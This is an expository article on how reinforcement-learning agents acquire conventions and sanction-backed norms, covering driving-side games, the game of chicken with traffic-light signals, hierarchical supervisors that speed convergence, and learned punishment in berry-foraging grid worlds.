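# Learning social norms in multi-agent reinforcement learning

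## What counts as a norm among agents that learn from reward

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several artificial agents share an environment, and each learns by trial and error to increase its own reward. Social norms are shared standards for which behaviour is approved or disapproved, and people usually uphold them by reacting to one another's conduct. Norms matter for these agents because self-interested learners get into difficulties that human groups often use norms to escape. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, give the example of driverless cars from competing companies. Each car tries to carry its passenger as fast as it can, and the resulting congestion slows them all. A machine may also need to learn the existing norms of a community it enters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, describe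 a care-home robot that must find out where it may walk, when it may change the television channel and how the residents queue for snacks, none of which is written down.

Researchers use "norm" to mean different things, including the colour of berry that a population has drifted into planting and an exact prohibition in a computer program. Comparing their results requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning.

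### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its task policy maps what it observes to the probability of each action. Learning shifts the policy towards actions that have brought more reward, without anyone telling the agent which action was right.

Two driverless cars meet at a crossing again and again, and each can stop or go. A car earns 3 points if both stop, 4 if it goes while the other stops, 1 if it stops while the other goes, and 0 if both go and crash. Suppose the first car starts by choosing at random and keeps a running average of what each choice has earned. If the other car stops a fraction q of the time, stopping earns 1 + 2q on average and going earns 4q, so going earns more when the other car stops more than half the time. The first car therefore learns to go if its partner usually stops.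 But the partner is learning too, and it earns more by stopping if the first car nearly always goes. Each learner is part of the other's environment, so the problem each one faces keeps changing while it learns.

The crossing has a single situation and a single decision. A Markov game is the general model. It has a set of states (where both cars are, what colour the light shows), a set of actions for each player, a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward function for each player. Usually a player sees only part of the state. Each agent *i* tries to maximise

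$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r^i_t\right]$$

the expected sum of its rewards $r^i_t$ over time, where the discount γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Vinitsky and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. Discounting is bad news for cooperation, whose costs tend to come first.

### Why cooperation fails to start and fails to last

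The crossing is already a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses these dilemmas and lists their standard conditions. Mutual cooperation must give an agent more reward than mutual selfishness, more than being the only cooperator, and more than an even mix of exploiting and being exploited. There must also be greed (exploiting a cooperator gives more reward than cooperating with it), fear (mutual selfishness gives more reward than being exploited), or both. The crossing has greed without fear, since stopping for a reckless driver still gives a reward of 1 and crashing gives 0. The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear.

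In a game with more than two players, one can compare a player's reward for cooperating with its reward for defecting at each possible number of other cooperators. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses this comparison to define fear and greed. Fear means that defecting brings more reward when few others cooperate, and greed means that it brings more when many do.

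Agents learning to cooperate face two practical obstacles. In the start-up problem, no agent begins to cooperate because too few others do, so its effort would be wasted. In the free-rider problem, enough agents already cooperate that each gains by leaving the work to the others. Solving one problem may not solve the other. Punishing idle agents does little if the group hasn't settled which job needs doing, and even once it has, each agent can still leave that job to someone else.

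### Two test games

Much of the research uses two grid worlds that resemble video games. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents eat berries of several colours. An agent can replant an unripe berry in a different colour, which takes time and earns nothing. Berries of a given colour ripen faster the more of them there are, so an orchard of a single colour feeds everyone best, but the agents prefer different colours. The original version, in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020), had 24 agents and five colours. Each agent earned 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other.

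Vinitsky and colleagues use a smaller version whose rules are simple enough to work through by hand. It has 16 agents, 384 berry sites and three colours. Eight agents prefer red, eight prefer green, and nobody prefers blue. At each step, an empty site grows a berry with probability 0.0000025 times the number of sites of its colour. With 128 sites of each colour, the orchard produces at most about 0.12 berries per step. With all 384 in one colour, it produces up to 0.37, three times as many. If an agent replants one site in another colour, starting from the even mix, the whole group gets only one extra berry every 200,000 steps, so the agent gains almost nothing. Replanting the last site that differs from the rest yields about two extra berries per thousand steps, but all sixteen agents compete for them, so most of the benefit goes to the other fifteen.

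Köster and colleagues separated the two obstacles experimentally. When the orchard began all yellow, the agents left it that way and ate as much as the game allows, even though most of them preferred another colour. When it began with five colours and all agents had the same taste, free-riding was the only obstacle, and the agents stopped contributing once the leading colour reached about 58% of the berries. Splitting the population into four equal groups with different tastes added the start-up problem, and rewards fell to their lowest level.

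In the game Clean Up, agents collect apples, worth 1 point each in the version of Hughes and colleagues, from an orchard that depends on a river for water. The river fills with waste, which slows the growth of apples and stops it entirely beyond a threshold. Each episode begins just past that threshold, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. The cleaning tool works only at close range, according to the rules in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of such games, so a cleaner must leave the apples to the others. To check that this is a dilemma, Hughes and colleagues took the cleaning tool away from some agents, gave the rest a small group reward to keep them cleaning, and compared what the two kinds of agent earned.

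Ordinary Clean Up has only one pollutant, so agents can't disagree about which to clean. Vinitsky and colleagues added a second and made apple growth depend on the imbalance between the two. Agents achieve nothing if they clean both equally, so they face a coordination problem like the one in Allelopathic Harvest.

Agents in these games can also zap one another with a beam. Under the rules of Vinitsky and colleagues, a first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts takes away 10 points and removes the target for another 25 steps. Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and eating tends to turn them grey, so a grey agent is probably a free-rider. The designers had to weaken this colour marking in Allelopathic Harvest because agents had learned to recolour berries rapidly just to avoid looking grey. A sanction is an act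 that shows disapproval of another agent and lowers its reward. Not every zap is a sanction, because some agents zap a rival only to reach the berries first.

### Four senses of the word

In the loosest sense, a norm is any regularity that is not explicit in any single agent's code, a view that *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) attributes to classical studies. This definition separates emergent norms from designed institutions, but it would also count traffic jams as norms. Four narrower senses are more useful.

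A *convention* is one of several workable patterns of behaviour, which each agent prefers to follow as long as the others do. Driving on the right is the usual example. It can hold without any disapproval, because the risk of a head-on collision is enough to deter drivers from using the left. Köster and colleagues measure conventions by comparing the mix of berry colours a population produces with the mix expected if every agent planted only its favourite colour. For four equal groups, each with a different favourite colour, the expected mix is a quarter of each, and the further the actual mix departs from this, the more conventional the behaviour is.

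Puelma Touzel defines a norm as a pair of policies, one prescribing what the player should do on seeing a signal and one describing what the player expects the other to do. At a crossing with a traffic light, two colours and two actions allow four fixed policies (always stop, always go, obey the light, do the opposite), and therefore sixteen norms. Many are foolish, such as "always go, and expect the other always to go", which would lead to a crash if its expectation were correct. In this scheme, a norm is rational if no other prescription would do better given its description of the other player. A shared signal lets two rational norms support what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium.

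A *public classification backed by sanctions* is closer to what most people mean by a social norm. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) defines social norms as community-based evaluations that some behaviours warrant approval and others disapproval. The evaluation is social in that anyone may expect a representative member of the community to share it. A classification institution is an entity, such as a court or the elders of a village, that issues these labels for a community. The idea comes from machine learning, where a spam filter likewise sorts each message into one of two categories.

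Hadfield and Weingast's earlier model, in *What is Law?* (2011), shows why the labels have to be shared. A seller has two customers, who can punish the seller only by buying nothing for one period. Suppose the price is 10, delivering properly costs the seller 5, and next period's profit is worth 0.9 of today's. Over two periods, an honest seller makes 19. A seller who cheats one customer and loses only that customer's next order makes 19.5, so a boycott by one customer doesn't deter cheating. If both customers stay away, the cheating seller makes only 15. Punishment therefore works only when both customers agree on what counts as cheating. Neither can see the other's private judgement, so they need a common source for the definition.

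An *explicit conditional rule* states that under certain conditions an agent must, may or must not do something. The fifty norms in NormGym are written this way in the program, but the newcomer who has to learn them never sees the text. Some forbid entering a zone, while others restrict movement to particular turns, require a queue to form a zigzag, or reserve seats for one social group. Each norm takes what an agent has just done and any relevant circumstances, and returns 1 for permissible or 0 for impermissible.

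In work on indirect reciprocity, where agents help strangers because third parties may later reward them for it, a norm is a *rule for assigning reputations*. The rule gives an agent a good or bad reputation based on what it did and to whom. One rule might condemn every refusal to help, while another might excuse refusing someone who already has a bad reputation. Two populations with these different norms could behave equally generously for a long time, and the difference would show only when an agent refused to help someone with a bad reputation.

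These senses overlap. An explicit rule can be the text of a public classification, and a reputation rule is a classification enforced by withholding future help. Convention differs somewhat because it needs only expectations about what others will do. Köster and colleagues take this point from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who distinguishes such expectations from beliefs about what others think one *should* do.

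### Telling a norm from its neighbours

Hadfield and Weingast name biology, technology and prices alongside social norms as sources of order. An observer who sees only regular behaviour cannot tell which source produced it.

A norm leaves an action possible and attaches a reaction to it, whereas a wall makes the action impossible. Li and colleagues built NormGym on this distinction, so an agent can't infer that a move is permitted from being able to make it. An agent that breaks the norm completes its move, and a red cross then appears on the agent for one step.

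Suppose everyone keeps to the right because the road slopes that way. A driver could keep left, but it would take more effort. No individual's code mentions this regularity, so it counts as a norm under the loosest definition. It is not a convention, since each driver would keep right whatever the others did, and it is not a classification, since nobody minds if a driver keeps left. To test whether a learning agent's choice depends on the others, we can put it among drivers who keep left and see whether it learns to change sides. If it does, its choice depended on theirs. This is a better test than levelling the road, which can mislead because learned behavior may persist after its cause is gone. The agents of Köster and colleagues, for example, store estimates of what each action is worth and revise them slowly, much as people form habits, so drivers that learned this way would keep right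 for a good while on a level road.

Norms differ from habits but may also depend on them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that people mostly comply with norms without deliberating, as when they lower their voices indoors. The test for a norm is therefore how other agents respond when an agent acts differently, not whether it acts automatically.

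Prices are harder, because a learner's arithmetic does not distinguish them from sanctions. In NormGym the newcomer's reward at each step is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\omega$$

where ω is 1 if the community has just sanctioned it and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. If a forbidden short cut saves more than λ, a pure reward-maximiser takes it and pays. Imagine a community in which everyone does so, cheerfully. There is still a public label and still a penalty, so the NormGym definition is satisfied. Hadfield and Weingast ask for more, namely that behaviour follow the classification, with acts labelled wrongful less common than the rest. By that standard the fine has become a fee. This seems the better verdict, though it depends on the amount: raise λ far enough and the same rule governs behaviour again. Li and colleagues guard against the ambiguity in their scoring. Their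 main measure counts an episode as a success only if the newcomer finishes its task with no violations at all, so it cannot buy its way to a good score.

A designer can also produce good conduct by changing what an agent wants. Hughes and colleagues made agents averse to inequality by subtracting from each agent's reward an amount that grows with the gap between its own recent rewards and those of others. An agent that dislikes being ahead may clean the river even if nobody has ever punished it for idling. The extra term is a pseudoreward, a motive built into the agent rather than a reward from the environment. It is more like a conscience or a taste than a norm, because no community has classified any behavior as acceptable or unacceptable. The distinction is less clear when the motive concerns other agents' conduct. An agent that dislikes being behind may start punishing free-riders, and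 if many do, the group has a pattern of sanctions that the designer never specified. Vinitsky and colleagues go further by adding a pseudoreward for punishing whatever the group already punishes, so the designer gives agents the urge to conform but the group determines what they punish.

Finally, a norm can exist even if nobody has broken it for years. It consists in what agents would do if someone broke it, so an experimenter can reveal it by sending in an offender. In the boycott model, for example, customers never carry out a perfectly effective threat. A definition that counts sanctions would miss such a norm because no sanctions occur. Their absence also causes problems for learning agents. A newcomer sees no corrections to learn from, which is why Li and colleagues script at least one resident to misbehave in every learning episode. Established agents may be at risk too. When Vinitsky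 and colleagues let their agents keep learning from sanctions indefinitely, cooperation rose early and then decayed. They could not establish the cause, but one plausible explanation is that a network forgets how to judge offences it no longer encounters.

### The norm level and the task level

The hard cases depend on distinguishing two parts of a system that are easy to confuse. The task level learns to act in the environment, for example by harvesting, cleaning or crossing the road. The norm level represents or sets the norm, and may be a separate program, a component inside each agent or a line of text. It can also be absent, as in the experiments of Köster and colleagues, where a convention exists only in the 24 task policies that jointly produce it.

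Hadfield and Weingast ask which community any normative order covers, where its evaluations come from, and how they influence individual choices. For artificial agents, it helps to ask more mechanical questions about where each method stores the norm, who or what writes it and from what signal, and how it affects behaviour.

In the berry-planting convention, no one writes the norm, and it is spread across the agents' separate networks. Each agent learns from its own rewards, which come from berries and from being zapped. The norm consists only of the agents' behaviour, so they need no separate step to apply it. In NormGym, the researchers wrote the norm into the environment's code, where it triggers sanctions. The newcomer forms its own version, a belief in plain English with a confidence score, and revises it after watching other agents' moves and the red crosses that follow some of them.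 This belief affects behaviour only if the newcomer also acts on it while pursuing its task, which it may fail to do even when the belief is right. Li and colleagues therefore included a condition in which they told a language model the norm, to separate failures to learn a rule from failures to follow one.

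## Conventions learned from reward, and supervisors that speed them up

A population of learning agents can settle on a convention without a separate norm level, as long as each agent keeps track of which actions have brought reward. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Emergence of Social Conventions*, studied this approach because setting rules in advance is not always practical. A designer may not know what the society will be like, the society may change, and working out a full set of rules may take too much computation. The paper's agents used a simple method called highest cumulative reward, choosing the action that had earned the most reward over the last few encounters.

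### Strangers learning which side to drive on

Earlier models usually let agents watch a large share of the encounters between others. In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau (2007) studied a harder problem, in which encounters are private and an agent meets a different partner each time. They called this social learning, to distinguish it from learning against one fixed opponent, and asked whether a whole population would converge on the same pattern when several patterns were equally good.

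A follow-up paper, *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2007), sets out the procedure. In each iteration, the program pairs each agent in turn with a random partner. It assigns the two roles of the game at random, both agents choose an action, and the agent whose turn it is updates its estimates. That agent sees what its partner did, but not who the partner was or what the partner earned. Two drivers each get 4 points if they choose the same side of the road and lose 1 point if they choose different sides.

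One of the learning methods is Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action a is worth. These encounters have no later consequences, so the update is just a running average:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(a) + \alpha\, r$$

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and α is the learning rate. With α at 0.1, an agent that values driving on the left at 1.5 raises its estimate to 1.75 after meeting another left-driver and lowers it to 1.25 after meeting a right-driver. The agent takes the side with the higher estimate nine times in ten, and otherwise explores by choosing at random.

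The population converges because small majorities grow. If a fraction x of drivers keep left, driving on the left earns 5x − 1 on average and driving on the right earns 4 − 5x. At an even split, both earn 1.5. If chance raises the share of left-drivers to 55%, left earns 1.75 and right earns 1.25, so more agents move to the left and the gap in earnings widens. The game favours neither side, and each became the convention in roughly half the runs.

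When any agent could meet any other, Sen and Airiau's populations converged. Two populations that rarely mixed could end up with different conventions, as countries have with which side of the road to drive on. How quickly agents converged depended heavily on how they learned. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, placed 225 agents on a 15-by-15 grid and counted a norm as established once the average payoff reached 3.5. This is a strict test, because agents that explore a tenth of the time average only about 3.5 even when they all prefer the same side. Q-learners needed about 100 iterations. Agents using WoLF ("win or learn fast"), which adjusts slowly when they are doing well and quickly when they are not, needed about 1,000. Agents using fictitious play, which count their partners' past actions and respond to the observed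 mix, needed about 50,000.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that agents who could meet only their four nearest neighbours converged faster than agents who could meet anyone. An agent with four neighbours meets each of them often and has fewer habits to adapt to. This outweighed a risk the researchers had worried about, that local groups might settle on different sides and then take a long time to reconcile.

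A few agents that never change their behavior can also speed up convergence. In a population of WoLF learners, two or more agents that always drove on the right had this effect, but a single one did not. Even with one permanent left-driver and one permanent right-driver, all the other agents ended up driving on the right in the runs shown.

### Conventions that use a signal

Sen and Airiau's agents also learned who should yield when two cars reach a crossing from neighbouring streets. No single action works as a convention, because the drivers crash if both go and waste time if both yield. But each driver sees the other car on either its left or its right, and can learn a separate policy for each case. "Yield to the car on the left" then solves the problem. Each driver can use the other car's position as a signal for what to do and what the other driver will probably do.

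Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay built a theory of norms on this idea in 2019, and Puelma Touzel restates it for Markov games. In this theory, a norm combines a prescription for oneself with a description of the other player. An example is "always go, and expect the other driver always to stop". The prescription is the best response to the description, so the norm is rational. But two drivers who both hold it will crash. It works only against the complementary norm, "always stop, and expect the other always to go". Morsky and Akçay call a norm consistent if its prescription is still the best choice against someone following the same norm. They prove that only consistent norms can be evolutionarily stable, which means they survive small intrusions by agents who follow a different norm.

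Two drivers following a shared signal are in a correlated equilibrium if neither can gain by ignoring the signal, given what it implies the other will do. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are statistically independent.

The crossing described earlier, which game theorists call the game of chicken, shows how much a signal can help. Each driver gets 3 if both stop and 0 if they crash. If only one goes, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. Suppose there is no signal and each driver independently stops half the time at random. Stopping and going then earn the same on average, so neither driver can do better by changing. All four outcomes are equally likely, and each driver averages (3 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2.

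Now suppose a traffic light always shows red to one driver and green to the other, and each driver sees each color half the time. The driver who sees red knows that the other will go, so stopping gives a reward of 1 and going gives 0. The driver who sees green knows that the other will stop, so going gives 4 and stopping gives 3. Both therefore obey the light, and each averages (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5.

The drivers can do better still if the light sometimes shows red to both, since they then get 3 each. But a driver who sees red will be tempted to go if the other has probably been stopped too. Let b be the fraction of encounters in which both see red, and suppose the light never shows green to both. A given driver sees red in b + (1 − b)/2 of encounters, so when it does, the probability that the other driver also sees red is

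$$q = \frac{b}{b + (1-b)/2} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

Stopping is at least as good as going only if q is at most 1/2, so b can be at most 1/3. The average payoff is 3b + 2.5(1 − b), or 2.5 + b/2, which is about 2.67 when b is 1/3. The arrangement works only because a driver who sees red doesn't know what the other sees. If the drivers could see both lights, each would go on a double red, hoping for the payoff of 4.

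For payoffs that make going more tempting, Puelma Touzel finds that drivers following a well-chosen signal can earn up to about 1.8 times as much as drivers who randomize independently. The meaning of the colours is partly arbitrary. Under the light that always sends exactly one driver, drivers who go on red and stop on green also earn 2.5. But if a third of encounters are double reds, drivers following this reversed code crash in all of those, and their average falls to about 1.67. Puelma Touzel also simulates populations in which a norm spreads when its followers earn more than the average. Nearly every starting mix ends with drivers obeying the light when double reds are common, but a substantial share end with the reversed code as double reds become rarer.

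### Supervisors that pool reports

Agreeing on one of twenty actions is harder than agreeing on which side of the road to drive on. Two agents picking at random from twenty actions will match once in twenty encounters on average, and different parts of a network may settle on different actions before they have much contact. *Hierarchical Learning for Emergence of Social Norms in Networked Multiagent Systems* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2015) added a layer of supervisors, higher-level learners that gather their subordinates' experience and send them advice.

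Their standard experiment has 100 agents on a 10-by-10 grid, divided into clusters of up to sixteen, with four actions to choose from. Two agents that match get 1 point each, and two that don't lose 1 each. After each encounter, an agent reports its action and payoff to its supervisor. The supervisor counts how many subordinates chose each action, takes the most popular as its candidate, and works out what that action earned on average. It then picks a neighbouring supervisor at random and switches to the neighbour's candidate with probability

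$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u_y-u_x)}}$$

where $u_x$ is the average payoff of its own candidate, $u_y$ that of the neighbour's, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The resulting action goes down to the cluster as its guide policy.

Subordinates use the guide to adjust how readily they change their behavior, but they do not copy it. An agent that has just played the guide action lowers its learning rate, its exploration rate or both, while an agent that has played something else raises them. The agent's own rewards still determine which action it comes to prefer.

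Yu and colleagues motivate the exchange between supervisors as imitation of the more successful, but with their settings, success barely affects the probability of copying, p. Average payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, so p always falls between 0.45 and 0.55. The popularity counts probably do most to steer the population towards a convention, with the exchange mainly spreading each cluster's choice to its neighbours.

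All three versions reached higher agreement than ordinary social learning. Adjusting the learning rate gave the quickest start. Adjusting exploration was slower at first, because an agent that explores among four actions usually picks another wrong one, which raises its exploration rate again, but agents held to the convention more firmly once exploration had fallen. Larger clusters improved agreement, and larger populations reduced it.

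### Rules and suggestions

A guide policy that names one action cannot express "yield to the car on the left", which requires different actions from the two drivers. The hierarchical heuristic learning strategy can express this norm because it gives separate advice for each role. *Accelerating Norm Emergence* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2016) introduced the strategy, and *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) extended the tests.

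1. Each agent plays one random neighbour and updates its own estimates.
2. Each subordinate sends its supervisor three things: the role it had, the action it took and the reward it received.
3. The supervisor revises its rating of every action in each role and adds a bonus for actions that often produce a high reward.
4. The supervisor blends its ratings with those of a neighbouring supervisor, giving more weight to whichever rating is higher.
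5. The supervisor sends down suggestions, which score every action, and rules, which forbid the worst ones for the next round.
6. Subordinates adjust their estimates and exploration, then choose among the permitted actions.

The bonus deals with a trap. In one of the test games, agents have six actions. Two agents who match on any of four good actions get 10 points each, and two who match on either of the remaining, safer actions get 7. Choosing two different good actions costs each agent 30 points, while any other mismatch pays nothing. Against a partner who chooses at random, a good action averages −13.3 and a safe one 1.2. Learners that go by averages therefore retreat to a safe action early and stay there. The strategy instead rates an action by

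$$\text{FMQ}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C \cdot f(s,a) \cdot r_{\max}(s,a)$$

where s is the agent's role, $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward the action has produced, f is how often it produced that reward, and C is a weight. Subordinates use this formula on their own history and supervisors use it on each round's reports. An agent choosing at random gets a 10 only about once in nine rounds, but a supervisor with fifteen reports will usually see at least one.

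Suppose a supervisor's final ratings for six actions in one role are 10, 4, 0, 0, 4 and 0. The supervisor subtracts the mean, 3, from each rating and divides by the standard deviation, about 3.6. The best action then scores 1.9, the two middling ones 0.3, and the rest −0.8. The supervisor makes a rule against any action that scores below −0.5, so it forbids three of the six. It can never forbid the action it rates highest, because that action's score cannot be negative.

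Suggestions are much gentler. If d is an action's score, the subordinate multiplies its own estimate for that action by 1 + 0.01d, which changes even the best action's estimate by only about 2%. If the estimate is negative, a favourable score lowers it further, which the designers almost certainly did not intend. The subordinate also multiplies its exploration rate by 1 − 0.05d, using the score of the action it has just played. The rate starts at 0.93, so agents begin by acting almost at random. An agent that keeps playing the best action cuts its exploration rate by about a tenth each round, and explores less than 5% of the time after about thirty rounds. With these settings, the bans and the falling exploration rate probably account for most of the supervisors' effect.

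### How much faster

Yang and colleagues used four six-action games to compare their strategy with ordinary social learning and with Yu and colleagues' method. The 2016 experiments used 500 agents unless stated otherwise, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs.

All three methods solved the plain matching game. The heuristic strategy was the fastest and ordinary social learning the slowest. In the game that requires partners to choose different actions, Yu and colleagues' method failed because it ignores roles, while the other two succeeded. In the high-penalty game, only the heuristic strategy reached the 10-point convention, and the other two reached a 7-point one. The same happened when each payoff was replaced by one of two equally likely values with the same average.

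The shape of the network hardly affected the strategy's speed. Yang and colleagues give these average numbers of rounds before convergence:

| Game | Grid | Ring | Random | Small-world | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action | 142 | 144 | 146 | 141 | 149 |
| Different actions | 141 | 146 | 136 | 141 | 144 |
| High penalty | 131 | 135 | 122 | 124 | 129 |
| High penalty, random payoffs | 153 | 157 | 162 | 162 | 163 |

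A small-world network has mostly local links with a few long-distance ones, and a scale-free network has a few agents with very many links. The scale-free result is the most useful, because ordinary social learning can get stuck in these networks, leaving different conventions in use at the same time. Changing the number of neighbours from 2 to 99 among 100 agents also made little difference, and convergence took between 139 and 144 rounds. By contrast, neighbourhood size mattered a good deal in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments. Supervisors carry information across the network, so agents depend less on whom they meet.

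The strategy converged more slowly with larger action spaces, but still within 1,000 rounds in every case from 3 to 21 actions. Neither of the two older methods converged within 10,000 rounds in large games.

The older methods lacked the bonus for high rewards as well as the supervisors' rules and suggestions, so these comparisons alone can't show that supervision was responsible. To separate the effects, Yang and colleagues removed one component at a time. In a three-action version of the high-penalty game, agents still found a 10-point convention without the bonus or without supervisors, but more slowly. With six actions, they found one only with both.

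The hierarchy also does not have to be very centralised. With 100 agents, convergence sped up as clusters grew to about fifteen members, then levelled off at roughly 100 rounds. A single supervisor of all the agents did no better than several with fifteen subordinates each, and would have been a single point of failure.

### When a supervisor fails or has interests of its own

Yang and colleagues disabled up to five supervisors in the high-penalty game. The population converged more slowly with each supervisor lost, but still did better than under ordinary social learning. Subordinates without a supervisor go back to learning from their own encounters.

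A supervisor that keeps working but gives bad advice is more dangerous. The 2018 experiments come closest to this case with stubborn agents, which always play the same action. When these agents were ordinary members of the population, the hierarchical methods resisted them better than social learning did, because supervisors' advice diluted the influence of neighbours. But in a population of 500 agents divided into 20 groups, stubborn agents swayed the population faster as supervisors than as subordinates.

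This did no harm in the experiment, since both conventions were equally good. All the games in these studies give the two players the same interests, and supervisors, who also play, have no reason to mislead anyone. Allelopathic Harvest would be different, because its agents prefer different berries. A supervisor that prefers red berries could forbid its subordinates to plant green ones. They would have to obey, so they would never find out whether planting green earned more reward, and their reports would contain no evidence against the ban. Blending the supervisor's ratings with another's offers some protection, but only if the other supervisor doesn't share the bias. Yu and colleagues' method is safer in this respect, because a bad guide can unsettle agents that have found a good action but cannot stop them from playing it.

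Subordinates could abuse the system too, because the supervisor's bonus depends on the highest reward that anyone reports, and the supervisor can't check it. Frequency weighting protects against lucky accidents but offers little protection against a large lie. Suppose ten subordinates report on an action whose true maximum is 10, and one falsely claims 1,000. That report alone adds 100 times C to the action's rating, while ten honest reports of 10 would add only 10 times C.

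A population can sometimes abandon an established convention. Yang and colleagues let 100 agents settle on one of two equally good actions in the three-action high-penalty game, which took about 190 rounds. They then replaced the 20 best-connected agents with fixed agents that always played the other good action. By about round 450, the whole population had switched. If agents met at random, a learner would benefit from switching only once half its partners played the new action, so 20 fixed agents in 100 would not be enough. The switch probably happened because the fixed agents were so well connected, and the supervisors may have helped. In other tests, late intervention needed many more fixed agents than intervention at the start, and when the game had enough actions, it failed altogether. This resistance to change helps preserve a good convention, but it becomes a problem if circumstances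 change and the population needs a new one.

### A convention that nobody enforces

Researchers in this area call their results norms but generally mean conventions. Vouros (2015), in *The Emergence of Norms via Contextual Agreements in Open Societies*, explicitly treats norms as generally accepted standards and sets aside obligations, prohibitions and permissions. *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (2022) likewise studies cases in which nobody explicitly punishes violations. It cites James Kittock's common criterion that a norm has emerged once at least 90% of agents have converged on the same action. Mukherjee and colleagues are less consistent, because they quote a definition by which people who break a norm "are often punished when seen not to be acting in this way", yet their agents cannot see one another's encounters or recognise a past offender.

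A left-driver among right-drivers earns −1 instead of 4, but its partner loses just as much, and neither has expressed disapproval. No agent has classified driving on the left as wrong. Hadfield and Weingast require a shared evaluation of behaviour, so by their standard the population has a convention but not a social norm, however quickly the agents learned it.

The rules set by the supervisors in Yang and colleagues' work are closer to the walls discussed earlier than to norms. The supervisors label actions as forbidden, which resembles a norm, but subordinates cannot choose those actions, so there are never violations for anyone to react to. The supervisors also don't change anyone's rewards, unlike the learning regulators in other work that impose penalties.

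None of this matters much for choosing a side of the road, since following the convention is already in each driver's interest. In the game of chicken, it is not always. If the traffic light showed red to both drivers in half of all encounters, obedient drivers would average 2.75 points. The most they can average with a light they obey out of self-interest is 2.67. But a driver who saw red would know there was a two-thirds chance that the other driver had red too. Going would earn 2.67 on average and stopping only 2.33, so drivers would learn to run the light. An expected penalty of more than a third of a point would keep them obedient. To make both drivers stop every time, for 3 points each, somebody would have to impose an expected penalty of more than one point.

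## Learning to punish and obey when the designer fixes the rule

A penalty can stop drivers from running a red light, but someone has to impose it, and a self-interested learner has little reason to do so. The punisher loses points and time now, while the benefit comes later and goes mostly to others. Each agent would rather leave the job to someone else, which researchers call the second-order free-rider problem. A group could also punish agents that fail to punish, but then someone has to punish those who neglect that duty, and so on without end, as Dasgupta and Musolesi note in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* (2025).

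Punishing also takes skill. In a grid world, an agent must spot an offender, follow it, turn towards it and fire at the right moment. Agents start out moving at random, so many of their early hits land on agents that have done nothing wrong. They are unlikely to discover by accident that accurate punishment would eventually help the group.

A designer can remove the incentive problem by having the environment reward agents for correct punishment. The environment must then already contain a list of wrong acts, so the designer supplies the content of the norm and the agents learn only to enforce it and comply with it. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) compares this arrangement to medieval Iceland, where a public official called the law speaker could declare an act unlawful but there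 were no police. Ordinary citizens enforced the law, which let them take an outlaw's property.

### A poison that acts too late

Köster also led the berry-planting study described earlier, but in this game the agents eat berries. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) is an early version of the paper. Eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve, forage for 1,000 steps among 24 kinds of berry, each a different colour. A berry normally earns 4 points, and berries grow back so quickly that agents hardly compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent starts to earn only 1 point per berry. The agent sees no sign that it has been poisoned.

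Without help, agents must work out which earlier action caused a later loss, which is a hard credit assignment problem. By the time its rewards drop, an agent has eaten many other berries and perhaps met several other agents. The training method probably made the problem harder, because the networks learned from sequences of 100 steps, and eating a pink berry and the first reduced reward it caused never appeared in the same sequence.

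Under a taboo, a loss follows the mistake much sooner. In the "important rule" condition, an agent that eats a pink berry becomes marked, changing colour in the other agents' view but not in its own. Any agent can fire a beam at any other, in which case the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, the shooter also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. The group loses 20 points on each correct punishment and 55 on each mistaken one.

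With these payoffs, agents have a reason to obey even if they never learn about the poison. Eating a pink berry earns an agent 4 points and being punished for it loses an agent 35, so eating pink berries loses points on average once others punish more than about one offence in nine. Punishment can also raise the group's total score. A poisoned agent forgoes 3 points on every berry, so the group recovers the points it loses from a correct punishment if that punishment prevents agents from eating seven berries while poisoned.

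### Enforcement comes before compliance

Köster and colleagues trained 5 populations without a taboo and 15 with a taboo on pink berries, for about a billion steps. Agents without the taboo never learned to avoid the poison and spent as much time poisoned late in training as early on.

With the taboo, the agents acquired their skills in a consistent order. They first learned to stop zapping unmarked agents, which only lost them points. They then got better at catching marked ones, and correct punishments rose. They began to eat fewer pink berries only after this, and punishments fell again as there were fewer offenders. After this early learning, the group scored higher than it would have without the taboo, even counting the points lost through punishment.

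The order makes sense because agents learn to comply by trial and error. An agent that eats a pink berry learns little if nobody punishes it or if the punishment comes much later. When the other agents punish quickly and reliably, it loses 35 points soon after eating the berry.

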